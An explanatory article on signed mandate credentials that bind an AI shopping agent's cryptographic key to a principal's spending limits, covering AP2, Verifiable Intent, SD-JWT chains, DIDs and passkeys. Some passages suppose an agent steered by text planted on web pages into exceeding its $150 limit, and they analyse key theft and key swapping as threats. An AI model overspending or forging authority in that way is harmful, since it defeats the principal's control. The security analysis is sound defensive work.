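# Mandate credentials bound to an AI agent's cryptographic key

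## What a key-bound mandate is and why agents need one

A mandate credential is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an AI agent may do for a person or organisation, called the principal. The agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as searching shops, filling a basket and paying. A key-bound mandate also contains a public cryptographic key belonging to the agent, so that only whoever controls the matching private key can use the mandate. Most of the design work concerns payments, and one of the most detailed designs is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. The construction is not limited to shopping, and AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the document that sets out the general model, treats payment as one possible use among others.

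Suppose a woman authorises an AI agent to buy a specific pair of shoes from a specific merchant for at most $150 within one hour, then goes into a meeting. Some minutes later, the merchant's server receives an order from a piece of software. The merchant needs to know whether she agreed to this purchase and whether the software placing the order is the software she authorised.

### Passwords, API keys and prompts

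The easiest way to let an agent buy the shoes is to give it a card number or a shop password and tell it the budget. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in which a traveller pastes card details and a spending limit into an agent's prompt. They object that the limit then depends on the reliability of the model, which may act unexpectedly or be compromised by an attack. The $150 limit exists only in the agent's input, so the merchant never sees it and the card would still work for a $900 purchase.

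An API key, the secret string that a program sends to an online service to identify its account, has the same defect. The service checks the string and then allows whatever the account allows. South and colleagues give an invented medical example. An agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, but it produces a diagnosis anyway, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. The login was valid, but it had no way to specify what this user could or should do.

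A password or an API key is also a bearer credential, meaning that it works for anyone who has a copy. An agent reads pages written by strangers, passes text to outside tools and often keeps logs, and a secret in its working text can leak by any of these routes. Giving agents such credentials is common all the same. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Both figures come from another publication, so they are best read as a rough indication. Consumers also seem to overshare their credentials with agents, a problem the US standards institute NIST pointed to in August 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

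Passwords and card numbers are enough for ordinary online payments partly because a person is present. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that payment systems assume a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, and that once an agent initiates the payment, the click no longer counts as evidence of anything. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also treats any agent that communicates through a language model as a potential attacker, even if nobody has tampered with it. This seems right, because a merchant cannot tell from an order whether the model behind it understood its instructions, misread them or followed somebody else's.

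### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A mandate replaces the sentence in the prompt with a text that outsiders can check, and the checking relies on two standard tools.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing "$150" to "$151" gives a hash that looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for a long document.

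A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks, since nobody knows a practical way to work back from the public key to the private one. The owner can then sign. Write *sk* for the private key, *pk* for the public key and *m* for the message:

- Sign(*sk*, *m*) produces a signature *σ*.
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) returns "accept" or "reject".

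In the common schemes, the software hashes *m* and signs the hash. Verification succeeds only if the private key matching *pk* produced *σ* for exactly this *m*. An accepted signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the text and that the text has not changed since, but not whether the text is sensible or who was at the keyboard.

"Tamper-evident" describes signed data more accurately than "unalterable," the word people often use. Anyone can change the price in a copy of a signed file, but the changed copy will fail verification. The signature therefore protects an order only if someone checks it and refuses the order when the check fails.

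The merchant also needs to know whose key it is, since it has never met the buyer and a public key is just a number. In a credential system, an issuer, such as a bank, signs a credential that contains the buyer's public key. The buyer is the credential's holder, and the buyer's device keeps the matching private key. The merchant is the verifier, which checks the credential and already trusts the issuer's signature. The merchant can then link a signature made on the buyer's device to a customer the bank vouches for.

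AP2 also allows a merchant to directly trust the company that provides the agent, which signs mandates after its customers have approved them. The buyer then doesn't need a credential in advance, but every merchant must decide which agent companies to trust.

### Bearer and key-bound credentials

Key binding restricts a digital credential to one holder, much as checking a boarding pass against a passport restricts it to one passenger. A key pair takes the place of the passport, so a thief gains little by copying the credential. Without key binding, anyone who has the credential can use it, like a cinema ticket.

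Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig (2016), in *Proof-of-Possession Key Semantics for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, standardised a way to do this for the JSON Web Token, a widely used format for short signed statements that programs exchange. The future user of the token generates a key pair and sends the public key to the issuer. The issuer puts that key in a field called the confirmation claim (`cnf`) and signs the whole token, so that nobody can swap in another key unnoticed. When the user presents the token, the verifier can reply with a nonce, a newly chosen value, which the user signs with the private key. The verifier checks the issuer's signature, then uses the public key in the token to check the signature on the nonce. Security engineers call this last step proof of possession. Because the nonce is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse a recorded answer.

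A password is sent to every service that asks for it, and an API key is sent with every request. With a key-bound mandate, the agent's private key can stay in one place, and the agent sends only signatures made with it. Someone who records all the traffic between the agent and a merchant then gets the mandate and some used signatures, but not the private key.

However, the mandate is bound to a key, not to a particular program. Jones and colleagues note that possession of a key is meaningful only while the key stays secret. If a thief copies the agent's private key, the merchant cannot tell the thief from the agent. Nor can the merchant tell apart two running copies of the agent that share a key. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that only some tie to hardware can enforce an instance's uniqueness.

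Key binding also sets no limit on what the agent may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which bounds the authority passed on. A credential can have either one without the other. A login token bound to the agent's key is hard to steal, but it may let the agent empty the account. Whoever first copies a $150 voucher code can spend it, although the loss is capped at $150. The buyer in the example wants the cap and the binding in one object, along with the merchant's name, the shoes and the deadline, and a mandate is roughly that object.

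### Two signatures

The mandate scheme depends on two signatures, one from the principal and one from the agent, and most misunderstandings about it come from confusing the two.

Let *M* be the mandate that the buyer approves. It contains the limits, an expiry time and the agent's public key *pk*<sub>A</sub>. The buyer reads it on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that no AI model operates, and on her approval her own key signs it:

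*σ*<sub>P</sub> = Sign(*sk*<sub>P</sub>, *M*)

In AP2's vocabulary *M* is an open mandate, because it does not yet refer to one transaction. The agent goes shopping and finds the shoes at the named merchant for $140. It then writes a closed mandate *C*, which refers to this one order by its hash, and signs it with the agent key:

*σ*<sub>A</sub> = Sign(*sk*<sub>A</sub>, *C*)

The verifier receives *M*, *C* and both signatures. It checks *σ*<sub>P</sub> with the principal's public key, then checks *σ*<sub>A</sub> with the *pk*<sub>A</sub> contained in *M*, and compares the order in *C* with the limits in *M*. AP2 splits the mandate into a part about the goods, which the merchant checks, and a part about the payment, which the payment companies check, but the logic is the same for both. If the buyer had stayed at her screen until the agent found the shoes, she could have approved the finished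 order herself. Her signature would then have covered *C* directly, and the agent would have had nothing to sign.

The principal's signature fixes the content of the mandate. Suppose the agent settles on a $400 pair, because it has malfunctioned or because text planted on a web page has steered it. If it edits *M* to read $400, *σ*<sub>P</sub> no longer verifies. If it writes a new mandate with a $400 limit, it cannot produce the buyer's signature, because it has no access to *sk*<sub>P</sub>. It can sign the new mandate with its own key, and that signature will be valid, but it gives the merchant no reason to accept the mandate, since the merchant trusts the agent's key only because the buyer named it in *M*.

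An agent that signed its own mandate would have no effective limits, because it could sign a new mandate with a higher limit at any time. The same problem arises if the agent can access the principal's key, or cause that key to sign without a person's approval, because a mandate that no person had seen would pass every check. AP2 therefore requires a company that signs mandates for its customers to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, and to prevent the agent from using it except through the trusted surface.

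The agent's signature shows that whoever is using the mandate controls the key that the buyer named. A thief who finds *M* and *σ*<sub>P</sub> in a log file has a genuine mandate signed by the buyer, but cannot place an order because he cannot sign *C*. The agent's signature also protects *C*, so nobody between the agent and the merchant can swap one order for another unnoticed, but it gives no protection against the agent itself.

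Both signatures can be valid even when the purchase is bad. If the agent pays $149 for shoes the merchant would have sold for $110 a minute later, every check still succeeds. Otsuka and colleagues make the general point that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

### Where the design came from

None of the cryptography is new. Jones and colleagues published the confirmation claim in April 2016 and compared it to still older mechanisms, such as the tickets of the Kerberos login system. Another ingredient is the Verifiable Credentials standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), under which an issuer signs claims about a subject and the holder can present them without going back to one central identity provider each time. South and colleagues liked that the standard lets a holder reveal some claims and withhold others. They still built their January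 2025 proposal chiefly on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, because it already had well-tested software for tasks such as revoking tokens. Their proposal has three tokens. One identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and the third is a delegation token, signed by the person, that refers to the other two and states the scope of the permission. The person's signature on the delegation token serves the same purpose as *σ*<sub>P</sub>.

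AP2 followed on 16 September 2025. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* reported that more than 60 companies were working with Google on it. The first version had an Intent Mandate for the buyer's conditions, a Cart Mandate for a finished basket and a Payment Mandate for the card network. Version 0.2, of April 2026, reorganised these into Checkout and Payment Mandates, each either open or closed. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presented purchases made in the buyer's absence as a main addition to the protocol, although the Intent Mandate had already covered them in outline. Google also used the announcement to hand the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

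Verifiable Intent came in between, and Shopifreaks' *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* (2026) dates its announcement to March 2026. Mastercard developed it with Google as a format for evidence of what a consumer authorised, and donated it to FIDO too. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it afterwards. The two overlap more than this suggests, since AP2 mandates are themselves signed evidence.

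### How far use has got

In January 2026, *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) cited the research firm Forrester as saying that agentic payments, defined as payments that agents initiate and execute without human intervention, still did not exist. Most of what people called agentic payments was assisted shopping, in which a person completed the purchase.

By late 2026, an AI agent had made at least one live purchase with Verifiable Intent. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that the agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had recorded in advance. The purchase went through Mastercard's agent payment service, and Ant International's merchant platform, Antom, handled acceptance. This shows that these systems can work together for a real consumer, but it provides no evidence about volume, fraud or disputes. Because the purchase used Verifiable Intent, it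 also doesn't show merchants checking AP2 version 0.2 mandates.

The same report covers a completed pilot in Singapore of Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard introduced in June 2026. Businesses use the product to issue credentials to their agents and set spending limits that apply at the point of payment. In the pilot, an agent bought digital services within a business's limits. Mastercard had earlier demonstrated the product live at a Cloudflare event. The pilot and the demonstration are both close in purpose to the shoe purchase, but a payment network can enforce a spending limit without a mandate that the merchant can check for itself.

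The rest is mostly announcements and drafts. The Paypers reports that Adyen, Fiserv, IBM and several other companies have "indicated support" for Verifiable Intent, which commits them to little. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* lists the specification as draft 0.1. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop standards from the two donated designs, and Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* lists members from Google, OpenAI, Mastercard and Visa among the chairs of the two groups responsible. NIST was still looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents and establishing that someone has delegated authority to them.

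This design may not prevail. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists AP2 alongside OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which standardises the agent's checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) says there probably won't be a single winner, so it advises merchants not to wait for one.

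## How a mandate is issued and tied to the agent's key

The buyer's mandate contains the agent's public key, so the agent needs a key pair before the buyer can sign the mandate. Issuance starts with that key pair and ends when the agent stores the signed mandate, all while the buyer is still at her screen. The agent can buy the shoes after she leaves for her meeting.

### From key pair to stored mandate

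The software around the language model controls "the agent's key", and the model neither generates the key nor signs with it. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which agents prove their identities to one another. The models in the prototype use external tools for signing because a model cannot compute a signature. AP2 suggests a similar arrangement, in which the model calls a tool and ordinary code checks the closed mandate before signing it.

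AP2 doesn't prescribe how to generate the key pair. Its examples use an elliptic-curve key on a standard curve called P-256. The software picks a large random whole number *d* as the private key and computes the public key as *Q* = *dG*. Here *G* is a fixed, published point on the curve, and *dG* is the sum of *d* copies of *G* under the curve's addition rule. The public key is therefore also a point, fully described by its coordinates *x* and *y*.

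Next, the agent drafts the mandate by converting the buyer's instruction into fields such as an item number, a merchant and a maximum price, and adding its own public key. AP2 lets developers decide how the agent converts the instruction, but if the buyer won't be present for the purchase, it requires the agent to repeat back what it believes she wants. If the agent has misread $150 as $1,500, the draft will still be valid in form, so the buyer has to catch the mistake by reading it.

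She reads the draft on the trusted surface, where AP2 requires deterministic code, not a language model, to handle all input and output. The trusted surface could be a wallet app, the card issuer's app, a browser, a phone's operating system, or a non-AI screen inside the agent's own app. In the last case, one company may supply both the agent and the check on it.

The ban on language models makes sense, because planted text that steered the agent into drafting a $1,500 mandate could also steer a model-written summary into showing $150. But deterministic code can also display a false summary if the summary doesn't come from the mandate. In AP2's sample wallet request for a $150 rabbit, the agent sends the confirmation screen's text in one object and the mandates in another. The wallet has to build its display from the mandates, or at least compare the two objects, because otherwise the buyer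 may sign a mandate that differs from what the screen showed.

If she approves, she confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. The surface then creates and signs the mandate and returns it to the agent, which stores it until it finds the shoes. Because a mandate can stay active for a long time, AP2 recommends that the agent's software let users manage the mandates they have approved.

### The open mandates for the shoes

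AP2 splits the buyer's limits between two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate specifies the shoes and the merchant, and the Payment Mandate sets the $150 limit. In the versions below, text after double slashes is commentary, and an ellipsis marks a shortened value.

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",          // type and version
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",         // what to buy
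      "items": [
        { "id": "line_1",
          "quantity": 1,
          "acceptable_items": [
            { "id": "trail-runner-w9",
              "title": "Trail Runner, women's 9" } ] } ] },
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",  // where to buy it
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "merchant_1", "name": "Example Shoes" } ] }
  ],
  "iat": 1777342357,                         // time of issue
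  "exp": 1777345957,                         // expiry, one hour later
  "cnf": { "jwk": {                          // the agent's public key
    "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
    "x": "QpSyxPQH…", "y": "37HLd7JJ…" } }
}
```

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",        // at most $150.00
      "currency": "USD", "max": 15000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",      // whom to pay
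      "allowed": [
        { "id": "merchant_1", "name": "Example Shoes" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",           // hash of the mandate above
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxbbt…" }
  ],
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957,
  "cnf": { "jwk": {                          // the same key
    "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
    "x": "QpSyxPQH…", "y": "37HLd7JJ…" } }
}
```

The `vct` field gives the type of mandate and ends with the format's version number. Software must match the whole string exactly, so a program written for version 1 will not misread a later version.

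The `line_items` constraint permits one pair of these shoes. Quantities have to match exactly, so an order for two pairs fails, as does an order for one pair plus socks. A verifier compares the item's `id` and ignores the `title`, which is for people to read. In AP2's sample mandate, also for shoes, the size is part of the `id`. If a shop used one `id` for every size, this constraint could not stop the agent from buying the wrong size.

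The merchant appears in both mandates because different parties check them. The `payment.reference` constraint contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so nobody can use the buyer's permission to pay for an unrelated order.

The amount is a whole number of cents, so $150 is written as `15000`. The short example of the constraint in AP2's documentation incorrectly gives a maximum of `100.50`, although the definition just above it requires an integer in cents. A developer who wrote `150` would cap the purchase at $1.50, and a verifier that read `15000` as dollars would allow a $15,000 order.

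The `iat` and `exp` fields count seconds from the start of 1970, and here they are 3,600 seconds apart. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but it doesn't require one. AP2's general rules also make `constraints` optional. An open mandate with a key and no limits is therefore well-formed, though a trusted surface would be sensible to refuse to sign one.

An open mandate must include the `cnf` field. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026) explains that a verifier may choose whether to enforce key binding in the underlying credential format. AP2 is stricter because an open mandate without a key would be a bearer credential.

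However, AP2's issuance steps don't include checking that the key in the draft belongs to the agent. The buyer can't judge the key as she can a price or a shop's name, because it looks like a string of random characters. If malware on her computer swapped in a thief's key before she approved, she would sign a mandate that only the thief could use. The limits would still hold, so the thief could buy only these shoes from this shop. But he might have them sent to himself, because AP2 defines no constraint on the delivery address.

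AP2 also leaves out other ordinary buyer requirements. It defines two checkout constraints, one for merchants and one for items, and neither lets a buyer require a return policy, even though AP2's sample order includes a 30-day one. Anyone may define a new constraint by publishing a unique name, a format and a method of evaluation. A verifier must treat a constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. This is safer than ignoring it, but it means a new constraint blocks purchases until merchants support it.

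### Hidden fields

The mandate that the surface signs can look different from the readable version above. AP2 uses SD-JWT, a signed token whose holder can reveal some fields and withhold others. For each entry that may stay hidden, the software picks a random value called a salt and computes

*h* = SHA-256(*salt*, *entry*)

Only *h* goes into the signed text. The agent keeps the salt and the entry, and sends both to a verifier that needs to see the entry. The verifier recomputes *h* and looks for it in the signed text.

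There is little to hide when the mandate covers one shop and one pair of shoes. If the buyer had approved three shops, though, the agent could show each shop only its own entry. Without the salts, a shop could hash its competitors' names and look for matches. Even with them, it could count the hashes to learn how many shops were on the list, so AP2 allows the trusted surface to add decoy hashes that match no entry.

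Splitting the limits between two mandates also helps the buyer bargain. AP2 directs the $150 limit to the companies that handle the payment, and a shop that doesn't know the limit can't simply raise its price to match. This helps less if the shop processes its own payments, as AP2 permits, because it then has to check the Payment Mandate itself.

### Who signs

AP2 offers two models for how a merchant can trust the signature on the buyer's mandate. In the user-credential model, the buyer's device signs the mandate with a key that an issuer has vouched for. In the trusted-agent-provider model, the company that supplies the agent signs the mandate.

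In the user-credential model, an issuer such as the buyer's bank first gives her wallet a credential containing her device's public key. When the agent needs a mandate, it contacts the wallet through OpenID4VP, a standard protocol for asking someone to present a digital credential. The protocol already lets the requester attach transaction details for the holder to approve, and AP2 puts the draft mandates there. After the buyer approves, the wallet signs a proof that it controls the device key, as it does whenever it presents a credential, but this proof also contains the mandates.

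Oliver (2026), in *Delegate SD-JWT*, sets out the extension that makes this possible. Normally such a proof is the end of the matter, since it shows a verifier that the right person is presenting the credential. Oliver lets the proof contain a `cnf` field of its own, so that it works as a new credential with the buyer as its issuer and the agent as its holder. The merchant can then follow a chain of signatures:

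- The issuer's key signs the buyer's credential, which names the device key.
- The device key signs the mandate, which names the agent's key.
- The agent's key signs the order.

One signature can cover several mandates, which Oliver notes is convenient when the key requires a physical action for each signature. For example, the buyer can approve the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate with one touch of the fingerprint sensor.

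AP2's verification rules rely on Oliver's text, a provisional individual draft written at Google and dated April 2026. Such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. Oliver also warns that a holder who delegates takes on the security duties of an issuer. Some of those duties, such as telling every merchant that she has withdrawn a mandate, are difficult for a shopper who has a phone rather than a bank's staff and servers.

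A merchant that accepts a user credential trusts the issuer to confirm the buyer's identity and, according to AP2, to ensure that the trusted surface creates mandates only after proper consent. When the issuer is a bank and the trusted surface is a wallet's approval screen, the bank is in effect vouching for that screen. This arrangement means the merchant doesn't have to know anything about the agent's maker, and the buyer can use one credential to authorise many different agents.

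In the trusted-agent-provider model, the agent passes its draft to a screen that its provider controls, where the buyer approves it. The provider's server then signs the mandate with the provider's own key. In the notation used earlier, *σ*<sub>P</sub> is now the provider's signature and *sk*<sub>P</sub> is the provider's key. The merchant must trust that the provider showed the buyer an accurate draft, obtained her approval and kept the signing key away from the agent.

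The two models differ most when a buyer disputes a purchase. AP2 describes mandates and receipts together as "non-repudiable" evidence, meaning that the signer can't plausibly deny having signed. If the provider signed, the buyer can still claim that she never saw the screen, and the merchant would need the provider's records to answer her. With a user credential, the signature comes from her device, so her denial is harder to sustain, though someone else may have used her phone, or her wallet may have displayed misleading information.

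In the user-credential model, a thief who takes over one buyer's device key can sign mandates only in her name, whereas a thief who obtains a provider's signing key can forge mandates for all its customers. But the user-credential model also has a central point of failure, because a dishonest or compromised issuer could vouch for device keys that belong to nobody.

The provider model looks easier to launch, because buyers don't need a digital wallet and a merchant could start with a few large agent companies. It becomes burdensome as the merchant has more providers to assess. AP2 also allows a mixed model, in which the provider issues user credentials to its own customers. Each buyer then signs with her own key, but the merchant still relies on the provider to vouch for that key.

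### Full key, thumbprint or DID

Either way, the signed mandate must identify the agent's key. AP2's examples include the whole public key in the mandate, as above. Other designs use a hash of the key, called a thumbprint, or a decentralised identifier (DID), which is a permanent name that points to a separate document listing the agent's keys.

If the mandate contains the full key, the verifier needs no other source. Including the full key is also common in practice. walt.id's *Credential Types Configuration*, which documents a product for issuing credentials, gives the full key as the binding method for SD-JWT credentials and DIDs for W3C credentials.

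A thumbprint is shorter. A P-256 public key takes up 86 characters in the usual encoding, while its SHA-256 hash takes up 43. oid4pay's *SD-JWT VC mandate*, a payment vendor's documentation, identifies the agent in this way, with the thumbprint in a field called `cnf.jkt`. Nobody can check a signature with a hash, so the verifier has to get the full key from somewhere else, usually from the agent. It hashes the key it receives and compares the result with the thumbprint:

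SHA-256(*pk*<sub>received</sub>) = *thumbprint*

If the two match, the verifier can use the key. A thumbprint therefore fixes the agent's key as firmly as the full key does.

Tying the mandate to one key is a drawback when the agent needs a new one, perhaps because its provider has moved it to another server or suspects a leak. Changing the key named in the mandate would invalidate the buyer's signature, so she would have to approve a new mandate. This hardly matters for a purchase that has to happen within an hour. But AP2 also supports recurring payments, including an example that allows one payment a month for up to twelve months, and few people would want to repeat the approval whenever a company replaces its keys.

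A DID solves this problem by keeping the key out of the mandate. Suppose the mandate names the agent as `did:example:7f3a`, and the document for that name lists the key *pk*<sub>1</sub>. A month later the provider replaces *pk*<sub>1</sub> with *pk*<sub>2</sub> in the document. The mandate and the buyer's signature don't change. The next merchant looks up the document, finds *pk*<sub>2</sub> and accepts orders signed with it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues list an agent's ability to change its keys without going back to an issuer among the advantages of DIDs.

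If a mandate identifies the agent by a DID, the buyer's signature covers the DID but not the document that lists its keys. Anyone who can edit that document can change which keys may use the mandate after the buyer has signed it. They could add their own key and use the mandate themselves, and every signature would still verify. A full key or a thumbprint prevents this because the buyer's signature then fixes which key may use the mandate.

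Who controls a DID document depends on the type of DID. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues anchor the documents in a distributed ledger, a shared database that several organisations run together, and only the holder of the agent's private key may update its document. A thief who copies that key could therefore replace the document's list of keys and lock out the real agent. It also matters who runs the ledger. The prototype used a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia, and neither of the two simulated organisations helped operate or govern it. The Agent Network Protocol, another scheme for identifying agents, keeps the documents on centrally managed web servers, so whoever runs a server controls the documents on it.

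A merchant that accepts DIDs therefore has to decide which types it trusts. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, points out that types such as `did:web`, `did:ion` and `did:ebsi` rely on different trust anchors and governance rules. If the merchant expects disputes, it should also keep a copy of the DID document from the time of the order, because the keys may change before anyone investigates. It doesn't need this copy if the mandate itself contains the key.

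DIDs also raise a privacy problem. They are meant to be long-lived so that an agent can build up a record, but this lets merchants link an agent's purchases by sharing data. A provider that generates a new key for each mandate avoids giving merchants a common identifier.

The full key seems the best choice for the shoe purchase. The mandate expires before anyone is likely to need a new key, and a DID would add another party that the buyer and the merchant have to trust. A DID makes more sense for a standing mandate that lasts for months, provided the merchant knows who can edit the DID document.

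### Verifiable Intent's layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a similar chain, but gives each link, which it calls a layer, a fixed place and a typical lifetime. A purchase made in the buyer's absence needs three layers.

| Layer | Signing key | Main contents | Key named in it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider's key | Email address, last four card digits, card scheme | User's device key | About 1 year |
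| 2 | User's device key | Limits on the checkout and the payment | Agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent's key | Final order and final payment | The agent's key again | About 5 minutes |

The second layer corresponds to AP2's open mandates. It contains a checkout part and a payment part, which must both have the same agent key in `cnf.jwk`. The agent produces the third layer as two tokens, one for the merchant and one for the payment network, and both contain the same hash of the order. If the buyer confirms the final order herself, the second layer contains the final values and no agent key, and it expires after about 15 minutes. The agent then only forwards what she has signed.

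The user's device key signs the second layer in both cases, so the chain resembles AP2's user-credential model. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* describes Verifiable Intent as compatible with AP2.

If the listed minimum lifetime of 24 hours is strict, the agent would keep its authority for at least 23 hours longer than the buyer intended, unless another part of the mandate enforced her deadline. Mastercard distinguishes limits that a machine can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions that only provide context, such as brand, colour and size. The buyer could specify women's size 9 shoes in the second layer, but the size field alone would not make a verifier reject a size 7.

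### A passkey as the signing key

A mandate could also use a key that many people already have. A passkey is a key pair that a phone or computer creates for one website and unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. At each login the site sends a random value, called a challenge, and the device signs it. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes replacing the random value with a hash of the mandate:

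*challenge* = Hash(*M*)

The device signs as usual, and its signature covers the whole mandate. Existing passkey devices need no changes. AP2 mentions a directly trusted passkey as a possible future model but doesn't specify that model.

Ganesan's design mainly concerns coding agents that log in to online services, and it takes more care over the agent's key than AP2 does. A separate program, which the language model cannot control, creates a key pair in secure hardware for one service. It also obtains evidence from the hardware about how the key is protected, tied to a fresh value supplied by the service. The person then sees a plain-language version of the draft mandate and signs it with a passkey. The mandate identifies the agent's key by its thumbprint and sets a minimum standard for the key's protection. The service checks the hardware evidence, the passkey signature and the mandate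 before it accepts the agent's key, which would make it harder for malware to substitute its own key.

Applying this to the shoes raises two problems. A passkey belongs to one website, so a merchant that the buyer has never visited would have no public key for checking her signature. She would need an account there, or the merchant would have to rely on another company that knows her passkey. Also, her device signs a hash without displaying the mandate behind it, so she still depends on the program that wrote the plain-language version. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, reports no measurements, and leaves it to user studies to find out whether people would read such approval requests carefully.

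## How the agent presents the mandate and the verifier checks it

Half an hour after the buyer left for her meeting, the agent has the shoes in a basket at Example Shoes for a total of $140. It also has her two open mandates, which don't refer to this basket. Before it can pay, it has to write and sign a closed mandate for each open one, and the merchant and the payment companies have to check the mandates.

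### The merchant signs the checkout

Before the agent signs, AP2 requires the merchant to give it a signed JSON Web Token containing the checkout, which is the finished order with its prices and terms. The sample checkout lists an order number, the merchant, the items, the total, and the shipping and return policies. The signature commits the merchant to the price, and everyone later in the process can refer to this exact order by its hash.

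AP2 leaves the checkout's layout to the surrounding shopping protocol. The closest fit is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for the messages agents and shops use to exchange catalogues, baskets and orders. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the merchant and the agent's platform first establish that both support mandates. After that, neither may switch back to an ordinary checkout in the same session, and the merchant must refuse any order without a mandate.

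A mandate may pass through several companies' software and may need to be verified months later. Rearranging the checkout's fields or adding a space changes its hash, even though the purchase is the same. UCP therefore has the merchant put the checkout into a standard form before signing it. AP2 uses a simpler method for its own hashes, in which each party hashes the encoded text exactly as received and keeps that text in case of a dispute.

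The hash of the signed checkout also goes to the payment companies, which aren't supposed to learn what is in the basket. If the same basket always produced the same signed checkout, a company could order the same items, hash the checkout it got back and recognise the buyer's purchase. The main AP2 specification prevents this by requiring ECDSA, a signature method that normally uses a new random number each time. It rules out Ed25519, which always gives the same signature for the same text. The security notes, however, permit Ed25519 if the checkout itself contains enough randomness. UCP's developers point out this inconsistency and add that their checkouts meet the looser rule anyway because each has a unique session number. The looser rule also seems sounder, because some ECDSA software derives its "random" number from the text and so repeats its signatures too.

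### SD-JWT with key binding

Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JWTs (SD-JWT)*, specified SD-JWT, the format of both mandates, for the IETF, the internet's main standards body, and it has since become RFC 9901. A holder who presents such a token with key binding sends a text with this layout:

```
<signed token>~<disclosure>~<disclosure>~<key-binding token>
```

The issuer signs the first token, which contains the salted hashes, and each disclosure reveals the salt and the content of one field. In AP2's sample bank credential, the signed token has four hashes and the wallet reveals three fields. One of the disclosures is:

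```
["Bu8Gie949nAgBdL6B657Mw", "card_network_code", "ACME"]
```

The long string is the salt. The hash of this disclosure is one of the four in the signed token, so the verifier can confirm that the issuer signed the card network value.

The holder writes a new key-binding token for each presentation and signs it with the private key that matches `cnf`. It has four standard fields:

- `nonce` is the verifier's newly chosen value.
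- `aud`, short for audience, names the verifier that the presentation is for.
- `iat` gives the time of signing.
- `sd_hash` is a hash of everything that comes before the key-binding token, including the disclosures.

If somebody removes a disclosure on its way to the verifier, `sd_hash` no longer matches.

### A key-binding token that is itself a credential

In an ordinary SD-JWT, nothing follows the key-binding token. Oliver's draft, which lets the buyer's device issue a credential to her agent, adds a field called `delegate_payload` to it. This field is a list that can contain hashes, and the matching disclosures contain the mandates. With a user credential, the chain for the shoes looks like this, with line breaks added for reading:

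```
<bank credential>~<disclosures>
~~<open mandate, signed by the buyer's device>~<disclosures>
~~<closed mandate, signed by the agent>~<disclosures>~
```

Each double tilde marks the start of a new token. If the agent's provider signs mandates for its customers, the chain has no bank credential and starts with the open mandate.

When `delegate_payload` has several entries, the agent must reveal exactly one of them to each verifier. The agent can therefore show the merchant only the Checkout Mandate and the payment companies only the Payment Mandate, even if one signature covers both open mandates.

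Oliver offers two ways to link a token to the one before it. The `sd_hash` field covers the previous token and its disclosures, so the agent has to pass on everything the buyer's device revealed. The alternative, `issuer_jwt_hash`, covers only the signed token, so the agent can drop disclosures. The choice affects the buyer's privacy. If her device uses `sd_hash` to link the mandate to her bank credential, and has revealed the last four digits of her card, every shop that receives the chain sees those digits. AP2 requires `sd_hash` in closed mandates, but this doesn't reduce her privacy at that point, because the agent chooses which parts of the open mandate to reveal just before it signs.

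In mid-July 2026, Oliver's draft was still at its first version (00), which expires on 23 October 2026 unless a new version replaces it. The IETF (2026) lists slides on the proposal for its OAuth working group's 24 July meeting, which suggests some interest but doesn't mean the group has adopted it.

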